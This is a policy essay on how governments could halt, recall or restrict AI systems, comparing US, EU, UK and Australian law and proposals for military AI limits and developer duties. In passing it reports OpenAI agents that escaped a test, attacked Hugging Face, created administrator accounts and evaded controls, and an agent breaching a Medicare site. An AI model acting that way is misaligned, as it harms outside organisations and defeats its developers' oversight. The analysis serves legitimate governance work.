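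The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, with separate approval.

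The order took effect within hours because Anthropic hosted the model. But it was poorly suited to the apparent problem. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, and the order's terms would have let the American keep access. Anthropic argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied generally, stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

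### What US law lets the government stop

Anthropic's statement did not name the law behind the directive. It was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which would explain why the order applied to Anthropic's staff.

It is less clear that a customer who types questions into a hosted model receives an export, because the model never leaves the developer's computers. In guidance from 2009, the department treated selling computing power over the internet as a service, not an export of the underlying equipment or software. Anthropic might have had a good argument, but it would have struggled to use it because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law under which companies challenge federal agencies.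 That leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that officials exceeded the statute. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

Export controls would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test without any foreigner obtaining the model. Other federal powers are also poorly suited to such an attack. The emergency law that President Trump used for his tariffs requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for obtaining supplies. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. No general federal law lets an agency halt an AI system because it is dangerous.

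### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has such a law, the AI Act. On 2 August 2026, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as Claude or GPT.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. Under Article 93 it can then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

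The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. The Commission can skip this period if the matter is too urgent, much as the Pentagon skipped the 30 days Anthropic would normally have had to respond under section 4713. A European court could later decide whether the matter was really that urgent.

These powers have two large gaps. First, the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. For example, the Commission could not order a European army to switch off a malfunctioning targeting system. A company that sells the same technology to armies and to the public must still follow the Act in its civilian business.

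The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI says the model that played the largest part in attacking Hugging Face was an internal prototype it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was already available to customers, so the Commission would have had a much stronger claim to authority over it. If a regulator's authority begins when a product goes on sale, it may not cover the period in which both of OpenAI's incidents took place.

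### Britain's missing power

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legal framework for the most advanced AI models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, among them that no authority has the power to restrict or halt deployment and that developers have no duty to report incidents. The country's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator.

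A House of Commons select committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and tests, prohibit a model's deployment and suspend services, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The power to pause training would fill the gap in the EU's law. But it would work only on companies within the regulator's reach, and the committee notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China.

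British ministers do have one general power for extreme cases. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security, if existing law would be too slow. Those regulations can ban specified activities, which could plausibly include running a dangerous system in a British data centre. They lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven if Parliament does not approve them. The Act has the clear conditions and quick expiry that American emergency law lacks, but it has no mechanism for informing ministers that an agent has escaped from a test.

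### Deadlines for reporting an incident

California, New York and the EU have each written reporting rules for developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how many days developers have to report, but a code of practice under the Act does. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code in 2025.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act, with its code of practice |
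| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Who gets the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cyber breach |
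| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but a developer that spends a month "validating and investigating the facts", as OpenAI described its work on the Medicare breach, might say it had not yet determined that there was an incident. A deadline that runs from when the developer first has good reason to suspect an incident would be harder to delay.

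The definitions matter even more. California's law covers incidents that involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Medicare breach fell far short of this. The Hugging Face attack might count because of how the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly argue that it did not. The final version of New York's law borrows heavily from California's definitions. The EU code's category of serious cyber breaches fits the Hugging Face attack much better, although the code's duty applies only to models on the market.

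None of these laws would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia. They require reports to a regulator in California, New York or Brussels, and leave it to the regulator to pass on a warning. US government guidance has a similar weakness. In October 2026 three federal agencies published advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents, but according to the TechRadar article, it is written for the companies running the tests and offers little to the organisations their agents attack.

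A bill before Britain's Parliament would require victims to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This helps if the victim notices the attack. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it, but Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

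Australia has gone furthest in promising to make developers report rogue AI behaviour. On 10 November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a review into the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to report such behaviour immediately, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting rules, without creating a duty or setting a start date.

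### Can developers be left to decide?

Developers have a good claim to act first. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders closed the agents' message boards and removed the administrator accounts the agents had created, within hours of finding them. No government agency could have done this, since none had access to the systems or knew how they worked. Services Australia needed five days to take down one website after OpenAI told it what was wrong. The Fable 5 order was quick, but it shut out every customer over a concern that the government did not explain in writing.

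OpenAI had the same speed, knowledge and access on 27 June and 7 July, and decided to continue testing. A developer that stops a test loses research time, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on others. Its knowledge can also be less useful when it is divided among teams. In this case, one team had seen the agents misbehave, another had judged that a test could continue, and the people in charge of responding did not have all the information. An outside inspector would have had less reason to want the tests to resume, but would not necessarily have made a better decision.

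The delay in telling Australia is harder to defend, because neither speed nor expertise required it. OpenAI could have investigated the breach and warned the agency at the same time. The case for letting developers stop a system at once is therefore much stronger than the case for letting them keep an incident to themselves.

Even with the legal power to halt the tests, the authorities could not have used it in June unless somebody had told them about the tests. These incidents developed far more slowly than a missile attack. Two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face, which was enough time for an outside authority to ask questions, hear OpenAI's answer and order a pause.

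## Where the limits and duties could be drawn

The limits on a military AI system could come from the Pentagon's own policies, a contract with the developer, an act of Congress, or an emergency power that expires. These options differ mainly in who can change the limits later and who would find out about the change.

### Any lawful use, with Pentagon policy as the limit

Hegseth proposed this in his January 2026 memorandum, and it has been department policy since. The 180-day deadline he set for rewriting contracts passed in early July. Under this standard, the Pentagon restrains itself through internal rules such as Directive 3000.09.

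Michael expects those rules to change often. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that at a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst asked him whether the rules were keeping up, while the Pentagon was seeking to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of a planned interceptor in orbit that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in "the first 90 seconds of launch", before the missile releases decoys. The 90 seconds in his missile question may come from this plan, in which case the deadline applies to a weapon the Pentagon does not yet have.

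A limit that the Pentagon can loosen by itself gives outsiders little assurance, even though new weapons need new rules and the Pentagon can write them faster than Congress. Congress has mostly responded by requiring the Pentagon to keep it informed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three such requirements, added in successive annual defence acts. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give written notice within 30 days of waiving the directive's review. The notice must explain the reasons for the waiver and how long it should last, but the Pentagon doesn't have to send another if the waiver runs longer. Congress would still have to pass a new law to block a change.

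The act for 2026 also required a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The method is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool with 40 expert users might be exempt.

### Contract limits with an exception for defence

Anthropic proposed a contract that kept its two usage restrictions but made an exception for missile defence and similar uses. Such a contract would be legal, but under Hegseth's policy, officials should not sign one. His department did accept some written limits from OpenAI.

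Critics object to contract limits for opposite reasons. According to Thayer, his institute told the appeals court that a supplier's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" can endanger operations even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. In *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that usage policies are unlikely to restrain a government because a developer can see very little of what happens on a classified network.

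Whether Conner or Thayer is right depends on who runs the model. Conner's objection applies to Claude Gov, since Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with it. Thayer's applies when the developer hosts the model and could turn a written limit into a filter. Conner concludes that Congress should write the limits into law.

### Rules set by Congress

Rozenshtein reached the same conclusion in February 2026. He argued that if Congress had set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten the company. This is plausible for weapons, where Anthropic mainly wanted better testing and oversight, but on surveillance Congress might have written a rule that Anthropic considered too weak.

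Several senators introduced bills in June, and part of their work reached the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Armed Services Committee largely adopted a proposal by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The text would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The text would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

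The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Two other bills show how the wording could affect missile defence. Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require the testing office to certify weapons that can attack without human supervision, and to have them retested after any significant software update. It would not prohibit autonomous systems that "intercept incoming threats where human supervision remains part of the operational design". This exception covers a class of uses without listing every missile, which Michael thought a written exception could not do.

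U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is stricter. It would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and limit each weapon to a set time, area and group of targets. It also refers to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so the Pentagon could not weaken this requirement by rewriting them. The human-control part of OpenAI's published weapons clause refers to Department policy without giving a date.

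One of Schiff's rules could weaken a missile defence. It bars an uncrewed weapon that has lost contact with its operators from selecting and attacking a target that a person has not already chosen. Read on its own, this would stop an interceptor in orbit from firing at a new missile after an enemy jammed its radio link. The rule makes sense for a drone that hunts people, but an interceptor probably needs an exception.

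The bills do less about surveillance. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. Autonomous weapons may have been easier to agree on because the committee could start from a directive the Pentagon already follows.

None of this was law in late November 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. A week earlier, a motion to begin debating the Senate's version had failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60. The House version is looser on weapons. Basumallik and colleagues found that the House committee's draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and let the department decide most of the content.

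The Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress does not finish by early January, the bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

That delay shows the main weakness of leaving the rules to Congress. A detailed statute could also be out of date within a year or two. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit them. But if Congress didn't act in time, the limits would lapse, as most of the Defense Production Act did for several weeks in 2025. It would be safer to require a review every two years and keep the rules in force until Congress changes them.

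### An emergency power that expires

Nobody has introduced a bill that would let the government override an AI developer's limits for a few days. The design below, made for this comparison, combines Dyzenhaus's demand for written law and independent review with Ackerman's rule that emergency powers end unless legislators renew them.

- **Trigger.** Sensors have detected an attack, an attack on essential services is under way, or an AI system is itself causing serious harm.
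- **Order.** An official named in the statute may order a developer to waive a usage restriction, lift a filter, keep a service running or switch it off. Each order covers one system and one purpose.
- **Limits.** The order cannot authorise surveillance of people in the United States or make a developer retrain a model.
- **Expiry.** The order ends with the emergency, and after seven days at most unless both houses of Congress vote to extend it. The official cannot issue a second order based on the same facts.
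- **Review.** The developer obeys first, then may challenge the order in a court that can see secret evidence.

An order issued during a missile attack would usually come too late, so the official would need to sign it beforehand, to take effect when an alert begins.

Congress has already created a similar power for electricity. Under a 2015 law, the president can declare a grid security emergency in writing, and the energy secretary can then order power companies to take emergency measures. Each order expires within 15 days, but the president can keep renewing the emergency without a vote by Congress. The law covers companies that own, operate or use important parts of the grid, so it gives no general power over AI developers.

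Ackerman worries that officials will use such powers for lesser problems, and that worry applies to this design too. The trigger also depends on facts that officials may be the first, or the only ones, to know. A false claim could stand for a week before anyone outside the government tested it. The ban on surveillance is meant to reduce the harm such a claim could do.

### What a developer could owe the military

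Whichever limits apply, the military needs to know what it has bought and whether it can rely on the system. The table lists five duties that would help.

| Developer's duty | Does law or contract already require it? |
|---|---|
| Disclose known failures and trained refusals | No general law does; a contract could |
| Test the model with the military before deployment | Partly: the Pentagon must test weapons, but no general law makes the developer take part |
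| Make no secret changes | Partly: deliberate sabotage is a crime, but no general law requires notice of an honest change |
| Give notice and time to switch before withdrawing | Partly, through standard contract clauses |
| Staff an emergency contact | No general law does; a contract could |

#### Known failures and refusals

A useful disclosure would list the kinds of requests the developer trained the model to refuse, the errors the developer has found and the uses it has never tested. Anthropic's disclosure would have stated that the company had not tested Claude for autonomous weapons. The list could not be complete. Because it would help an enemy, the developer should be able to deliver it through classified channels.

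The Senate's defence bill includes a weaker duty. Contractors using AI would have to submit an "AI bill of materials" before receiving a contract and update it within 48 hours, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA. A bill of materials normally lists components, so the Pentagon could learn from it which model is inside a product, but probably not how that model behaves.

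A developer may also hesitate to admit faults to a customer that could exclude it. To address this, the House Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee proposed a protected channel for contractors to report AI faults and dangerous incidents in its May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The draft would also forbid the Pentagon from punishing anyone just for making a report in good faith. MeriTalk notes that the House-passed bill includes the reporting programme. The protection would cover a warning that Claude misreads radar data, but not Anthropic's statements to the press or its refusal to change its terms.

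#### Joint testing

The Pentagon already tested each new Claude Gov model and could send Anthropic feedback. A contract could also require the developer to share what it knows about past failures and the military to supply realistic test scenarios.

Congress may make this harder in two ways. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes a Senate provision meant to stop companies from using government data to train commercial models. That protects secrets, but a developer that found a fault in a classified test might have to find other data before it could correct its public model. The House subcommittee's draft aims to put new AI systems on the Pentagon's general platforms within 30 days of public release. Thirty days may be long enough to test an office assistant but would be much too short to test a weapon.

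#### Secret changes

The Pentagon can fairly easily detect changes to a model file on its own computers by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's entire contents, and in practice changing even one of the model's parameters produces a different code. If the running model has the same hash as the approved one, nobody has altered the file. A matching hash doesn't show whether the approved model already had a hidden fault.

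A hosted model is harder to check because the customer has to trust the host to report which version is running. The customer can send test prompts instead. If a change affects one prompt in 1,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 63% chance of including at least one affected prompt, and a test of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Both tests would probably miss a change that appears only after a rare phrase.

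For hosted models, the contract could require the developer to give notice before ordinary changes and within hours after an urgent security fix. OpenAI's published terms do not promise such notice. The House subcommittee's draft would make the Pentagon keep a register of model versions on its general AI platforms. The register would help if developers reported each change.

#### Withdrawal and emergency contact

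The standard disputes clause requires a supplier to keep working during a disagreement, but it does not cover the period after the contract ends. The federal continuity-of-services clause, which agencies can add to contracts for vital work, has long provided up to 90 days of help after expiry. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so 90 days may be too short. A six-month transition would be reasonable if the government also promised not to cut off a supplier suddenly without an urgent reason.

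The developer's emergency contact should be an engineer with a security clearance and the authority to act, available day and night. This person would give technical help, and the military would never need to ask them for permission. OpenAI's agreement provides cleared engineers, but its published terms do not mention round-the-clock availability. The Pentagon would also need a staffed contact, because a developer's warning could otherwise sit in an inbox, as OpenAI's did for 36 hours in Australia.

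### What the government could owe in return

A developer that receives an order should be able to see who gave it and under what law. Under the existing regulation on priority orders, a rated order must carry a signature and a statement identifying the regulation the company has to follow. In 2026, by contrast, Hegseth announced on social media a boycott of Anthropic that no statute authorised, and the later letter about Claude Fable 5 did not explain the security concern.

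In an attack, an official may have to give the order orally. The official could state the legal basis in one sentence and confirm the order in writing within 24 hours. If the reasons are secret, the government could show them to company lawyers with security clearances.

The government should also keep a record of what it ordered and what the system then did. The Senate committee's text would require records of target selection for autonomous weapons, and Kelly's bill would also require records of the operators' actions. Neither requirement would clearly cover an order to lift a filter on a system used for analysis, so a contract or a broader statute would have to cover it.

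Finally, somebody outside the chain of command should review the order. Developers can already sue, but a court may take months and might never hear from people harmed by a secret use. Sending a copy to the congressional defence committees within a few days would at least let legislators know that the order exists. Congress already requires something similar when the Pentagon waives the directive's review, so this would be a modest extension.

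### Five cases

The table shows how the four proposals would apply to the same emergencies. The contract column assumes a contract with Anthropic's two restrictions and the hypothetical exception for intercepting uncrewed weapons. The Congress column uses the Senate committee's text, which is still a bill.

| Case | Any lawful use | Contract with carve-out | Rules set by Congress | Expiring emergency power |
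|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incoming missile | Allows the defence | Allows it | Allows it if people can supervise and stop the system | Allows it if an official signed the order beforehand |
| A drone swarm over a city | Allows it if the military has authority to fire | Allows shooting down the drones | Allows it with supervision | Allows it, but does not settle who may fire |
| A cyberattack on the power grid | Allows lawful help | Allows most help | Mostly does not apply | Allows it, and can lift a filter for a few days |
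| A claimed insurrection used to justify mass surveillance | Allows whatever government lawyers consider lawful | Forbids it, but the developer may never find out | Offers only weak protection | Cannot authorise it |
| A model found to be faulty in mid-operation | The Pentagon may stop using it, but nobody has to warn it | Depends on a duty to disclose faults | Requires manual control and a record of failures for weapons | Can order a shutdown, or wrongly keep the model running |

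#### The missile and the drones

All four proposals allow missile defence, as long as engineers have connected and tested the system beforehand. They differ over supervision, which "any lawful use" leaves to the directive and the Senate text would require by law. If an interceptor has only 90 seconds, nobody could check every shot, so supervision probably means watching the whole defence and stopping it when something goes wrong.

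A drone swarm is slower but harder to identify. A drone flying at 150 km/h takes four minutes to cover 10 km, enough time for a person to look at some of the targets. Over a city, the targets might include police helicopters and delivery drones.

The phrase "any lawful use" is little help with the swarm. The Pentagon's statutory power to bring down drones inside the United States mainly covers its own facilities and missions. The president could still claim authority to repel a sudden attack, but an officer might not know whether a group of unidentified drones counts as one. Neither removing the developer's restrictions nor issuing it an emergency order would settle that. The drones over Langley showed that the government has to decide in advance who may fire.

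#### The power grid

In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. An outage that long leaves time to telephone a developer, so the emergency contact is much more useful than in a missile attack. An engineer could help if the model refused to examine malicious code because it misidentified the defenders as attackers.

Anthropic's two restrictions would rarely limit the response, since Claude Gov's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations. The surveillance restriction might matter if investigators wanted to search the internet traffic of millions of Americans to trace the hackers. The Senate bills focus on weapons, and Kelly's bill defines the use of force as "kinetic", meaning physical, so its rules on force would not cover a purely digital response.

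The emergency power works best in this case because the attack on the grid may last for days, a filter may block legitimate defenders, and an order can name the power companies that need help. Private companies own much of the grid, so a statute could cover the people trying to repair it when a Pentagon contract might not.

#### The claimed insurrection

Suppose a president calls large protests an insurrection and orders the Pentagon to buy the location records of everyone in five cities. An AI system would then combine the records to find the organisers. Government lawyers may argue that buying the data is legal, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" would give the developer no ground for objecting.

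Anthropic's restriction forbids using its model for surveillance, but the company could not detect a breach on a classified network. A developer that hosts the model could block this use with a filter, but the Pentagon fears developers having that control in wartime. The emergency power excludes surveillance, so an official who ordered it would have to break the statute openly or claim some other authority.

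The best protection would be a law that specifically bars agencies from buying and combining such records without a warrant, because it would apply to every supplier. The House passed a bill in 2024 that would have done part of this, but the Senate did not. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put stronger limits in the defence bill. Even a specific law would need inspectors with access to classified systems, or people outside the agencies might never learn that officials had broken it.

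#### The faulty model

Suppose the Pentagon is using a model to plan an evacuation that has already begun, and the developer learns from another customer that the same version sometimes swaps two digits in map coordinates. None of the proposals ensures that the Pentagon hears about the fault in time. That depends on the developer's duty to disclose it and on someone being available to receive the warning.

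Once warned, the commander should normally decide whether to keep using the model. Staff who know about the swapped digits can check each coordinate by hand, while a sudden shutdown might leave them without a plan. The developer should offer the previous version and explain what it knows, but it should not switch the model off on its own unless the contract allows this for a defined danger. An official could misuse an emergency order to keep a dangerous model running, so the developer should be able to put its warning on the record.

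For the most serious incidents, the House subcommittee's draft would require a written plan to correct the fault, and proof that any measures in the plan are in place "before continued operational use". That rule is sensible between operations, but during an evacuation it could force the commander to stop using a model whose fault the staff already know how to work around. Congress could let a commander finish an operation already under way, provided he knows about the fault and records his reasons for continuing.
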